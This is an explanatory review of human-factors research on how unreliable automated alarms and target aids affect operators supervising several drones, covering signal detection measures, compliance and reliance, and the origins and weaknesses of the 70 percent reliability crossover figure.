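# How Unreliable Automation Affects Operators Who Supervise Several Vehicles

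## Supervising several vehicles with aids that make mistakes

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for machines, monitors them and steps in when something goes wrong, instead of steering by hand. Airline crews do this with an autopilot. With drones and ground robots, this approach might also let one operator look after several vehicles at once. The operator cannot watch every camera and gauge all the time, so automated aids have to do much of the monitoring. Examples include an alarm that sounds when an engine overheats and software that marks possible targets in a video.

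Since the early 2000s, psychologists and engineers, several with U.S. Army funding, have run experiments on how the aids' mistakes affect the operator. They have asked whether a bad enough aid is worse than no aid, whether false alarms do a different kind of harm from missed events, and how the answers change as one person supervises more vehicles.

*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, divides the operator's job into five roles taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning the mission, instructing the machines, monitoring them, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. The number of vehicles one person can manage depends a good deal on how much each vehicle does for itself, and it tends to drop as the operator has to do more by hand. In one study the review describes, participants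 who commanded missiles in flight while messages interrupted them could handle 16 before their performance fell. Studies of air traffic controllers had found a similar limit of 17 aircraft. Some estimates for drones are lower.

### One operator, four drones, two aids

An operator might supervise four drones that are searching farmland for parked trucks. Each drone flies its assigned route by itself and sends back video. Each also has four gauges for its onboard systems, so the operator has four video feeds and sixteen gauges to watch. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an early simulation in which pilots had to watch four gauges for a single drone.

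The operator has two aids. The target aid puts a box around anything in the video that resembles a truck, and the fault aid sounds a tone when its software classifies a gauge reading as out of range. The operator can look at the raw video and decide that the boxed object is a hay bale, or look at the gauge and see that the needle is in range. The operator can also accept the alert without looking.

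While the operator reads the gauges on the second drone, nobody is watching the video from the first. People also respond more slowly and make more mistakes just after switching tasks, according to research that Chen and colleagues review, and this operator switches constantly. Wohleber et al. (2019) identify this switching, supported by automation, as what distinguishes flying several drones from the standard laboratory tests of sustained attention.

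Both aids only report, so their errors do harm only through what the operator does or fails to do. A false tone takes a couple of seconds of the operator's time if the operator glances at the gauge, and much more if the operator orders the drone home. A fault that the aid misses may do no harm if the operator happened to be checking that gauge anyway. Other kinds of automation can also act. Chen and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale on which a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a time limit. These levels correspond roughly to what researchers call management by consent and management by exception.

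Armed forces are now testing setups that resemble the four-drone scene. In 2026 the British Army completed eight weeks of experiments with eight drones that its operators command as a group, and it planned more trials for 2026 and 2027, according to Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory. According to Mediafax's *Noul război*, a Romanian news report on the same trial, the operator sets the overall objective and software coordinates the aircraft, so one person could manage a group that would otherwise need an operator for each drone. The U.S. Department of War's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator program is "designed to enable a single operator to command a mixed fleet" of unmanned vehicles, according to a department statement quoted in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The manufacturer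 Thales has begun flight trials of a system for putting several drones under one operator, Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reported. Civil shipping is moving more cautiously in the same direction. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body that regulates shipping, has been drafting a non-mandatory code for autonomous ships. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, describe a remote supervision mode in which a person ashore monitors a single vessel and intervenes only when needed.

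### Four outcomes and what to count

An alert from the fault aid can be right or wrong, and so can its silence. That gives four outcomes:

| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid alerts** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Aid stays silent** | Miss | Correct rejection |

H, M, FA and CR are the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Every common measure of an aid is a ratio of some of these four counts.

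- Reliability, the share of all judgements that the aid gets right, is (H + CR) / (H + M + FA + CR).
- The base rate, or how often the event really occurs, is (H + M) / (H + M + FA + CR).
- The hit rate is H / (H + M), the share of real events that set off an alert.
- The false-alarm rate is FA / (FA + CR), the share of non-events that set off an alert.
- Positive predictive value is H / (H + FA), the share of alerts that are true.
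- Negative predictive value is CR / (CR + M), the share of silences that are correct.

The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. The first divides by all the occasions when nothing was wrong, and the second divides by the alerts. They can differ enormously, and Bayes' theorem gives the connection between them:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

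Suppose the fault aid has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, and a gauge is really out of range in 10 of its 100 judgements. The aid catches 9 of the 10 faults and misses 1. In the 90 cases with no fault, it sounds the tone 18 times and stays silent 72 times. It is right in 81 of the 100 judgements, so it is 81 percent reliable. But only 9 of its 27 alarms (33 percent) are true, and the other 18 send the operator to check a healthy gauge. When the aid stays silent, it is right 72 times out of 73.

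An aid that never alerts would be correct in 90 of the 100 cases. That makes it 90 percent reliable, nine points higher than the working alarm, but it is useless because it misses all 10 cases that need an alert.

This result depends mostly on the base rate, or how common faults are. The table below varies the base rate while holding the aid's hit rate at 90 percent and its false-alarm rate at 20 percent.

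| Faults per 1,000 judgements | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Reliability | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 100 | 400 | 85% | 82% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 180 | 720 | 81% | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 198 | 792 | 80% | 4% |

Reliability hardly changes from the top row to the bottom, while the alerts go from mostly true to almost always false. Experiments often use event rates near that of the top row, because researchers need enough events to measure anything. Dixon and colleagues, for instance, put a gauge failure in half of their trials. Faults and targets are usually rarer outside the laboratory. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that warnings often have a low positive predictive value even when the detector is very sensitive. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance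 Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite air traffic control systems in which well over half of the conflict alarms may be false.

A single reliability figure is therefore a poor guide to what the operator experiences. The operator hears an alert and has to decide whether to look, or hears nothing and has to decide whether to trust the silence. Reliability averages those two situations in proportions that depend on the base rate. The same problem applies to the best-known number in the field, the crossover point, which is the reliability at which an aid becomes no better than having none. Chen and colleagues cite studies that put it at about 60 to 70 percent. The fault aid in the worked example is well above that, yet two-thirds of its alerts are false.

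Reliability also depends on what the experimenter counts as one judgement. Dixon and colleagues divided their sessions into 30-second trials, each with or without a failure. Wickens and Colcombe counted each aircraft that appeared on a cockpit display. A fault alarm on a real drone runs continuously, so somebody has to choose the intervals. Suppose the 100 judgements in the example were 100 minutes of flight. Dividing the same flight into half-minutes, with the same faults and tones at the same moments, raises the number of correct rejections from 72 to 172. Reliability rises from 81 to 90.5 percent, although the alarm still gives the same 27 alerts, 9 of them true.

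### Sensitivity and the alert threshold

A yes-or-no alert is usually based on a numerical score. The fault aid might combine temperature and vibration readings into a score and sound the tone when the score passes a set level, called the alert threshold. Failing engines tend to score higher than healthy ones, but the two ranges overlap, so the aid will make some errors wherever the designer sets the threshold.

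Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of this problem, represents the scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for healthy engines and one for failing ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the aid's sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). The position of the threshold is the criterion, c. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, give the usual formulas:

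d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The fault aid has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and a c of −0.22. A negative c means a low threshold, which makes alerts more likely. For comparison, Wiczorek and Meyer built two alarms with neutral thresholds for a task in which half of the items were faulty. The alarm with a d′ of 2.6 was right 90 percent of the time, and the one with a d′ of 1.05 was right 70 percent of the time.

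Raising d′ requires better sensors or software. Designers can move the threshold without either, but reducing one kind of error this way increases the other. They usually set the threshold low because they assume that a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer call this the fail-safe approach and blame it for the large number of false alarms in safety-critical workplaces.

Suppose a designer instead keeps the fault aid's d′ at 2.12 but raises the threshold until the false-alarm rate is only 2 percent. The formula then gives a hit rate of about 53 percent. Over the same 100 judgements, the aid would produce roughly 5 hits, 5 misses, 2 false alarms and 88 correct rejections. Reliability has risen to 93 percent and most of the alerts are now true, but the aid gives no alert for half of the faults. Researchers call such an aid miss-prone because most of its errors are misses.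 With the lower threshold, the same aid was false-alarm-prone.

Wickens and Colcombe built such a pair of aids. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a stand-in for flying, while an aid warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. The version with a neutral threshold produced 36 hits, 10 misses, 10 false alarms and 24 correct rejections. The version with a lower threshold produced 42 hits, 4 misses, 16 false alarms and 18 correct rejections. Both were right 60 times out of 80, or 75 percent, but the second made four false alarms for every miss.

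### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways an operator can depend on an aid. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students do a detection task that resembled running a production plant, with a warning indicator that was more valid in some conditions than in others. The students adjusted only partly to these differences and kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment. The results suggested to Meyer that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, compliance and reliance. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, included the distinction in a general analysis of how people should respond to warnings.

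Compliance is acting on an alert when it sounds, and reliance is assuming that nothing is wrong when it doesn't. An operator supervising four drones complies with the fault aid by checking the gauges or bringing the drone home when the tone sounds. The operator relies on the aid by searching the video and leaving the gauges alone while there is no tone. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, describe over-compliance as accepting every alert without confirming it, and over-reliance as taking silence for safety and not checking the system for a long time. They prefer to treat both terms as descriptions of behaviour rather than of trust, since people sometimes report high trust in a machine and then do the job by hand.

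Meyer predicts that false alarms lower compliance and misses lower reliance. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, restate the reasoning in terms of predictive values. A sensible operator would judge an alert only by how likely it is to be true (the positive predictive value) and silence only by how likely it is to be correct (the negative predictive value).

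Dixon and colleagues explain how each kind of error should affect the operator's work. After enough false alarms, the operator responds to alerts late or ignores them. After enough misses, the operator stops trusting the aid when it is silent and keeps checking the raw gauges for problems it missed. This takes attention away from the operator's other work, called the concurrent task, which for the four-drone operator is the search for trucks. An experimenter can therefore measure compliance by how quickly and how often people respond to alerts, and reliance by how well they do the concurrent task while the aid is silent.

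Wiczorek and colleagues use a different measure, one that compares people with themselves. They have each person do some of the task with no aid, as a baseline, and calculate the person's own criterion c there. Then they calculate it again for the cases where the aid signalled a problem and for the cases where it signalled that all was well:

compliance = c(no aid) − c(after an alert)

reliance = c(after an all-clear) − c(no aid)

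A score of zero means that the aid's signal did not shift the person's judgement at all.

Stating the prediction in terms of false alarms and misses simplifies it slightly, because both predictive values depend on both kinds of error. In the example of 100 judgements, cutting the hit rate from 90 to 50 percent while keeping the false-alarm rate at 20 percent lowers the share of alerts that are true from 33 to 22 percent, since there are now only 5 true alerts alongside the 18 false ones. Doubling the false-alarm rate instead, with the hit rate still at 90 percent, lowers the share of silences that are correct only from 98.6 to 98.2 percent. When faults are rare, an operator who followed these probabilities would therefore have some reason to comply less with a miss-prone aid, but almost no reason to rely less on a false-alarm-prone one.

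People do not always respond to an aid's alarms and silences according to how likely each is to be correct. The participants in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* behaved as Meyer predicted, but in the study by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms reduced participants' reliance as well as their compliance.

Wickens and Colcombe point out that a low alert threshold also has two opposing effects on the concurrent task. It produces few misses, so the operator can leave the gauges alone and concentrate on the search. But it also produces more alerts, and each one the operator checks interrupts the search. In the worked example, the low threshold gives 27 alerts per 100 judgements and the high threshold gives about 7. Meyer's distinction does not determine which effect is larger, and Wickens and Colcombe think these opposing effects are why earlier experiments that varied the threshold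 had such ambiguous results on the concurrent task.

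## Where the 70 percent threshold comes from and how firm it is

The 70 percent threshold comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, a 2007 paper by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. They collected experiments that compared people working with an imperfect aid to people working without one, and concluded that people do better alone when the aid is less than 70 percent reliable. Later authors often quote the figure but seldom explain it.

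### How Wickens and Dixon reached 0.70

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, rebuilt the analysis for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and describe the original method in detail. Wickens and Dixon accepted a study only if it met four conditions:

- People could see all the raw data, and the aid had no information that they lacked.
- One group or session worked from the raw data alone, and at least one other also had an aid that made mistakes.
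- The authors reported enough detail for a reader to work out the aid's reliability.
- Participants had met the aid's errors in training, or at least knew that it could be wrong.

The first condition matters for drones. The synthesis doesn't cover an alarm that reads a vibration sensor for which the operator has no gauge. Because the operator can't check such an alarm or monitor the vibration without it, the alarm might be useful even at a reliability well under 70 percent. The last condition excludes people who believe that their aid never errs.

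Sources disagree on how many studies passed. Rein and colleagues report 16, while Schuler's University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), reports 20. Sixteen is better supported because Rein and colleagues went through the set study by study and name the ones they kept and dropped, although their lists come to 17. The sources agree that the calculation used 35 comparisons between aided and unaided work. There were more comparisons than studies because many experimenters tested several reliability levels or measured both errors and response times.

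Wickens and Dixon gave each comparison a score. They called a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time.

| Score | What happened in the experiment |
|---|---|
| 1 | People did significantly better with the aid than without it |
| 0 | There was no significant difference |
| −1 | People did significantly worse with the aid than without it |
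| 2 or −2 | People did significantly better (or worse) than with another aid that had already scored 1 (or −1) |

Only a few comparisons scored 2 or −2. If people did worse with an 80 percent reliable aid than alone, and worse still with a 60 percent reliable one, the 80 percent aid would score −1 and the 60 percent aid −2.

They then plotted the scores against reliability and fitted a straight line. More reliable aids tended to score better, and the line crosses zero at a reliability of 0.70. The 95 percent confidence interval for that crossing runs from 0.63 to 0.77. Schuler reports that reliability accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the scores.

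Most of the 35 comparisons scored only the task that the aid helped with. Some also scored the concurrent task, and Schuler reports that on this measure Wickens and Dixon found people compensating for a poor aid in ways that protected their other work. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason why people keep using flawed automation: it saves mental effort for other tasks. An operator with four drones might let a 65 percent reliable alarm watch the gauges, miss a few faults and find more trucks. Anyone who scored only the gauges would conclude that the operator should have switched the alarm off. In Schuler's own dissertation experiments, participants similarly gave up some accuracy in detecting threats so that they could attend to a tracking task.

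### The FAA's second attempt

The FAA revisited the number when it was considering putting predictions from its Conflict Probe software on the radar controller's screen. The software predicts, up to 20 minutes ahead, whether two aircraft will come too close. At the time, only the controller at the planning position (the "data side") could see the predictions. Controllers generally thought the software produced too many false alerts, so Rein and colleagues wanted to set a minimum accuracy for it.

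They kept nine of the studies that Wickens and Dixon had used and added three. They dropped four because the unaided condition wasn't close enough to the aided one, three because they compared unaided work only with the average over several reliability levels, and one because it lacked the detail needed for the calculation. They also counted every measure separately, whereas Wickens and Dixon had sometimes averaged them. This gave 34 comparisons from 12 studies.

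The bigger change was to replace the scores with effect sizes. Statistical significance depends on how many people took part, so a small study can contain a large difference that scores 0, and a large study can turn a trivial difference into a 1. Rein and colleagues used Cohen's d:

d = (mean performance with the aid − mean performance without it) / standard deviation

A positive d means that the aid helped. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. Their data show that the old scores could obscure both large effects and large differences between effects. One aid worsened performance by about one standard deviation (d = −1.01), but the result was not significant, so the 2007 rule would score it 0. Effects of 0.43 and 6.46 were both significant, and each would score 1, or at most 2.

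The line through the 34 effect sizes was

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

At the crossover point the aid makes no difference, so d is zero:

7.11 × reliability = 4.64

reliability = 4.64 / 7.11 = 0.653

The FAA's 65 percent falls within the interval that Wickens and Dixon gave, and Rein and colleagues call it very close to 70 percent. But reliability explained only 24 percent of the variation in effect size (R² = 0.24), so whether an aid helped depended mostly on other factors.

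To see how stable the figure was, they drew 34 comparisons at random from their 34, allowing repeats, and fitted a new line. They did this a million times. The middle 95 percent of the resulting crossover points ran from 0.39 to 0.72. An aid that is right 39 percent of the time does worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, so the lower end puts almost no limit on how bad a useful aid could be. The real uncertainty is probably wider, because this method treats the comparisons as independent, and several come from the same participants doing the same task.

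Two comparisons from a visual search experiment by St. John and Manes had an unusually large influence on the fitted line. In that experiment, an aid that was 95 percent reliable improved novices' performance by about six standard deviations. Without the two comparisons, R² falls to 0.13 and the crossover point falls to 0.62.

### Almost all the harm comes from one laboratory

Nine of the 34 effects are negative, and all nine come from two studies by the Illinois group: a simulation of one drone with an unreliable fault alarm, and the gauge-monitoring experiment by Dixon and colleagues, with aids that were 60 percent reliable. Rein and colleagues point out that the two studies used very similar tasks. Without these studies, they say, nobody could estimate a crossover point, because every other effect is zero or positive. A line through the 24 remaining comparisons in their table reaches zero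 only at a reliability of about 30 percent, far below that of any aid tested in the set.

The 2007 synthesis has much the same weakness. Only five of its 16 studies found that an aid significantly hurt performance, and Rein and colleagues dropped three of those five because they lacked a direct comparison with unaided work. The closeness of 0.70 and 0.65 is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The two analyses also share nine studies, and both depend on the same laboratory for their bad results.

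This doesn't cast doubt on whether the Illinois participants did worse with their aids, but it leaves open whether the cause was reliability below 70 percent or something about the tasks. Eleven of the 34 comparisons involve an aid that was less than 70 percent reliable, and their effects range from −2.37 to 3.23, with an average of −0.12. The two best results among them come from another visual search experiment, in which an aid that was right 67 percent of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations. In a different laboratory, aids of nearly the same reliability made performance much worse.

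The table that Rein and colleagues published also records whether people had anything else to do. Sorting the comparisons by that column gives a much cleaner split than reliability does:

| | Comparisons | Aid helped (d above 0) | No effect (d = 0) | Aid hurt (d below 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aided task was the only task | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| People had other tasks as well | 15 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

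Ten of the 15 comparisons in the bottom row come from the Illinois studies, so the difference between the rows could partly reflect one group's methods. The other five still show a much smaller average benefit than the top row (d of about 0.3 versus 1.8). But two of the three studies behind those five tested pilots or certified controllers, who may have had less to gain from an aid because they were already skilled. Operators who supervise several drones belong in the bottom row, where the evidence is thinnest.

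### What the other measures predicted

Rein and colleagues also tested whether positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, predicted the benefit from the aid. They could calculate it for 30 comparisons and found no reliable relationship (r = 0.18, p = 0.34).

Their data suggest why. Positive predictive value leaves out misses, so an aid that gives two correct alerts and misses eight faults scores 100 percent. In one of the drone comparisons, 94 percent of the alerts were true and people still did worse than without the aid. In the St. John and Manes experiment, an aid whose alerts were true only 23 percent of the time improved performance by up to 1.84 standard deviations, perhaps because it narrowed down the candidates on a cluttered display, as aids in search tasks do. Combining thirty comparisons from tasks this different could easily hide a relationship that holds within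 any one task. Rein and colleagues still thought positive predictive value the most promising measure for controllers, who can immediately understand it as the number of false alarms for every true alert.

Hit rate did not predict benefit either. A higher false-alarm rate seemed to go with less benefit, but only because of four extreme comparisons. When Rein and colleagues removed those, the trend reversed.

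Overall reliability was thus the only measure that worked, but the experimenters had not all counted it in the same way. Some recorded no correct rejections, while in other experiments correct rejections made up as much as 95 percent of all events. One aid caught only 40 percent of the signals but had a reliability of 95 percent because signals were so rare. The 65 percent figure averages over these different ways of counting.

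The Conflict Probe shows what this does to an actual decision. FAA engineers had tested the software on about 17,000 simulated encounters, built from recorded traffic over Washington. They defined an encounter as two aircraft coming within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, and a conflict as less than 5 miles and 1,000 feet. With every correct silence counted, the best version of the software was 96.4 percent reliable. Many of those silences concerned aircraft that no controller would have worried about, such as a pair 24 miles apart. Rein and colleagues therefore also worked out a worst case that gives no credit for silence:

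worst-case reliability = H / (H + M + FA)

By this formula, the same software was 19.2 percent reliable, and about one alert in five was true. Its reliability was well above or far below the threshold, depending on which aircraft the calculation included. Rein and colleagues concluded that they could not say whether the software was good enough for the radar screen and asked for simulations with real controllers.

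They had other doubts about applying 65 percent to controllers. Only one of the 12 studies dealt with air traffic control, and most used people with no expertise in the task. Experienced controllers already do very well without help, so an intrusive aid might harm their work even if it were 80 or 90 percent reliable.

### What people do with a poor aid

Both analyses compare results with and without an aid but don't examine what people did when they used it. Wickens and Dixon made sure that participants could check the raw data, but Schuler notes that they didn't account for how people used that option. Schuler's own meta-analysis pools experiments that recorded how often people acted on an alert without checking it (blind compliance), how often they accepted silence without checking it (blind reliance), and how often they looked at the raw data first.

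Blind compliance rose with positive predictive value, with a regression slope of 0.74. Blind reliance rose with negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct, with a slope of 0.89. Checking fell as these values rose, with slopes of −0.52 after alerts and −0.90 after silence. The difference between the two checking slopes is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08), so it only weakly suggests that people react more strongly to misses than to false alarms.

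Linear slopes are consistent with people gradually relying less on an aid and checking it more as it becomes less reliable, though they can't rule out a sudden change at some point. Checking prevents errors but takes time, which may be why the harm from an unreliable aid so often appears in measures other than accuracy.

Whether people can check an alarm also makes a large difference to how often they ignore it. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), who had participants run a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were true between 10 and 90 percent of the time. When participants couldn't check the alarms, those with the least reliable ones ignored a great many of them. When they could look at the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even after the experimenters made looking more laborious. But when the concurrent task became harder, participants went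 back to ignoring alarms. An operator searching four video feeds can in principle look at any gauge, but may be too busy to do so and may therefore respond like the participants who couldn't check.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more recent test with an aid far below the supposed threshold. Students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or to an ellipse, on easy and hard examples. They worked alone, with an aid that was right 82 percent of the time, and with an aid that was right 50 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing between two options. The aid gave its suggestion through an avatar above the shape, with a different avatar for each level of reliability.

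In the first experiment, each participant did 400 trials under each condition, in separate sessions. The useless aid made people modestly slower than working alone (d = 0.29) but hardly affected their accuracy. Average accuracy differed by no more than about two percentage points across the three conditions, for both easy and hard shapes. The good aid improved accuracy on the hard shapes by only about one percentage point over working alone, and that gain could have been chance.

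In the second experiment, the conditions varied randomly from trial to trial. The good aid did improve accuracy on hard shapes (d = 0.63 against working alone) but made no difference on easy ones. With the 50 percent aid, people were about as accurate as when working alone, but again slower. They were slightly slower even with the good aid.

Zhang and colleagues also compared whole distributions of response times, since averages can hide changes in speed. If F(t) is the share of correct answers that people have given by time t, their measure of efficiency is

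C(t) = ln F(t) without the aid / ln F(t) with the aid

An efficiency of 1 means the aid changes nothing, and a value below 1 means it slows people down. Correct suggestions left efficiency at about 1, so they didn't make people faster. Wrong suggestions lowered it below 1 in the second experiment, but only on easy shapes in the first.

So an aid with reliability well below 70 percent slowed these students somewhat but barely reduced their accuracy. This result calls for caution for two reasons. The students had a single task and could ignore the avatar without consequence, whereas a busy operator can't ignore a tone that might mean an engine fire. Zhang and colleagues also excluded four of the 36 participants in the first experiment because their accuracy fell below 50 percent on hard shapes when the good aid was wrong, which they took as a sign that the four weren't engaged in the task.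 But trusting the aid too much could also produce such low accuracy, so the exclusion may have removed some of the people whom the aid harmed most.

### A sloping line and a moving zero

The figure has changed as later papers have cited it. Zhang and colleagues, citing Wickens and Dixon, give a "critical threshold" of 70 to 75 percent. Wickens and Dixon fitted a straight line, as did Rein and colleagues, so neither analysis shows the sudden drop implied by that phrase or by talk of performance collapsing. The FAA equation predicts a d of about 0.3 for an aid that is 70 percent reliable and −0.4 for one that is 60 percent reliable. A fall from 90 to 80 percent lowers the predicted d by the same amount. The crossover point is where this gradual decline passes zero.

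A straight-line fit can't rule out a sudden drop in performance either. To test for one, an experimenter would need to have the same people do the same task with aids at many levels of reliability, such as every five percentage points from 50 to 95 percent, and check whether a curve with a break fits the results better than a straight line. The studies in both syntheses mostly tested one or two levels each. The data so far don't establish a collapse, so "break-even point" is a better description.

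There is also a theoretical reason to expect no fixed threshold. Suppose a person and an aid look at the same evidence, make independent errors, and combine their judgements as well as possible. Signal detection theory then gives the sensitivity of the pair:

d′ of the pair = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²)

The squared term for the aid can't be negative, so a person and an aid, ideally combined, never do worse than the person alone. For example, a person with a d′ of 1.5 is right about 77 percent of the time when signals and non-signals are equally common. An aid that is 60 percent reliable has a d′ of about 0.5 under the same conditions, and would raise the pair's accuracy to about 79 percent. A 70 percent aid would raise it to 82 percent. An ideal user gains a little from any aid that is better than guessing and ignores one that isn't.

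Real users fall a long way short of this. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with an aid whose d′ was 3, which would make it right about 93 percent of the time with a neutral threshold and equally common signals. The aid also told them how certain it was. Person and aid together performed only about as well as the least efficient models in the comparison, and much worse than two people working together. The crossover point therefore depends on how well people combine an aid's judgement with their own, as well as on how good the aid is.

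A cruder user makes the point with less mathematics. Imagine an operator who simply adopts the aid's answer on some share s of the judgements and decides alone on the rest. If R is the aid's reliability and U is how often the operator is right unaided, then

accuracy = s × R + (1 − s) × U

This equals U when R = U, whatever s is, so the crossover point for such an operator is the operator's own unaided accuracy. A certified controller who is right 95 percent of the time becomes less accurate by following a 90 percent aid, while a novice who is right 60 percent of the time becomes more accurate by following a 65 percent one. Rein and colleagues had the same worry about experts. The formula assumes that the operator follows the aid at random. An operator who follows it only on the hard cases, where unaided accuracy is lower, could benefit from a less reliable aid.

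How much an aid of a given reliability helps also depends on the number of possible answers. Schuler describes simulations by Hutchinson and colleagues in which participants sorted underwater vessels into six types, with an aid whose reliability varied from 55 to 95 percent. If the six types were equally common, guessing would be right 17 percent of the time, so even the 55 percent aid was much better than guessing. On a yes-or-no question with even odds, a 55 percent aid would be only 5 percentage points better than guessing.

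The crossover point also depends on the base rate, and the reliability figure hardly reflects this effect. When only one reading in a hundred is a fault, the fault aid in the worked example is still at least 80 percent reliable, above every published threshold, but nearly all of its alarms are false. In 1,000 judgements it gives 198 false alarms. If each check takes three seconds, the operator spends about ten minutes looking at healthy gauges.

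Whether those ten minutes are worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault does. Suppose the operator would catch 5 of the 10 faults unaided and 9 by checking every alarm. Checking every alarm then catches four more faults but adds 198 wasted checks, or about two and a half minutes of work per extra fault. That is a small effort if a missed fault means losing the drone, but a large one if it means a slightly warm battery. Reliability alone cannot settle this, because it gives equal weight to misses and false alarms.

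Supervising more drones has two opposing effects on the threshold. It makes unaided monitoring less accurate, which should lower the threshold. An operator who watches one drone's gauges might be right 90 percent of the time without help, and the same operator with four drones perhaps 60 percent. By the simple formula, a 70 percent aid would harm performance with one drone and improve it with four, so relying on a mediocre aid would make sense when there is too much to do. But more drones also mean more alerts, each of which needs attention from an operator who has less to spare, and an aid that is often wrong can take more time than it saves. In the FAA data, every harmful result came from people who had other tasks, so the demand on attention may well be the stronger effect in some settings.

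## One drone with an unreliable fault alarm

In 2002 the U.S. Army was short of drone pilots and needed two people to fly each of its surveillance drones. It wanted one pilot to fly two or more. In *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, Wickens and Dixon (2002) first studied one pilot flying one drone, to see how much the pilot's tasks interfered with each other before anyone added a second. The University of Illinois group later used the same simulator to study unreliable fault alarms.

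### A mission with three jobs

The pilot sat at a 19-inch screen divided into four windows. The top left window showed the ground through the drone's camera from 6,000 feet, and the bottom left showed a map of the 20-by-20-mile area. A message box gave the coordinates of the next destination and a question to answer there. In the bottom right corner, four white bars, one for each onboard system, moved up and down roughly once every 40 to 100 seconds. A bar moving into its red zone meant that its system had failed.

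The pilot's most important job was to fly to a "command target", circle it, zoom in with the camera and answer a question about it, such as which weapons stood on the south side of a building. Along the way, the pilot had to look for "targets of opportunity", which were small and camouflaged. The third job was to watch the gauges and report any failure.

People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, so a pilot searching the terrain can't also read the gauges, but can still hear an alarm. When Wickens and Dixon moved some of the information from the screen to audio, this reduced some of the interference between tasks, but not the interference from zooming and panning around a target. They connect this to "cognitive tunnelling", in which a person concentrates on one task and leaves the others unattended for too long. A pilot who has tunnelled into a camera image may not look away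 for an alarm that is often wrong.

### Alarms at 80, 67 and 60 percent

*Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, by McCarley and Wickens, summarises two Illinois reports, from 2003 and 2004, on unreliable alarms in this simulator. Dixon and Wickens's 2006 article in the journal *Human Factors* is the usual reference for these experiments and appears to draw on the same work.

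The 2003 experiment had seven groups. One flew without automation, as a baseline. Three had a fault alarm, which was perfect for one group, 67 percent reliable and prone to false alarms for another, and 67 percent reliable and prone to misses for the third. Two had an autopilot, which was perfect for one group and 67 percent reliable for the other, where it sometimes flew off course. The last group had both a perfect alarm and a perfect autopilot.

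The perfect aids improved performance, and even the unreliable autopilot helped, but the alarms that were 67 percent reliable produced no gain over the baseline. The autopilot also improved the detection of targets of opportunity, while even the perfect alarm did not. McCarley and Wickens take this as a sign that automation that carries out an action helps more, and more dependably, than automation that only diagnoses a problem. But the two aids also took over different jobs. Steering demands continuous attention, and the gauges need only an occasional glance, so the autopilot relieved the operator of more work.

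The 2004 experiment varied the alarm's reliability and the kind of mistake it made. One alarm was 80 percent reliable and equally likely to miss a failure or to sound falsely. Two others were 60 percent reliable, one with three times as many false alarms as misses and the other with the reverse. A fourth group had no alarm.

The 80 percent alarm did no measurable harm, and pilots who had it found more targets of opportunity than the baseline group. Pilots with either of the 60 percent alarms found about as many of these targets as the baseline group but took longer to find them. They were also about two seconds slower to detect command targets than pilots with the 80 percent alarm or no alarm. Steering accuracy was the same in every group.

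Pilots with the miss-prone alarm also pressed a key to see their flight instructions again more often, 8.5 times on average compared with 3 times in the baseline group. McCarley and Wickens don't explain the difference. Pilots who kept checking the gauges may have had less attention left for remembering where they were going.

The two 60 percent alarms differed most clearly in how pilots responded to failures. Pilots took longer to report a correctly signalled failure when the alarm was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses. A heavy workload also slowed pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm more than any other group. Both results fit Meyer's prediction that false alarms reduce compliance. When either alarm missed a failure, pilots were slow to notice it.

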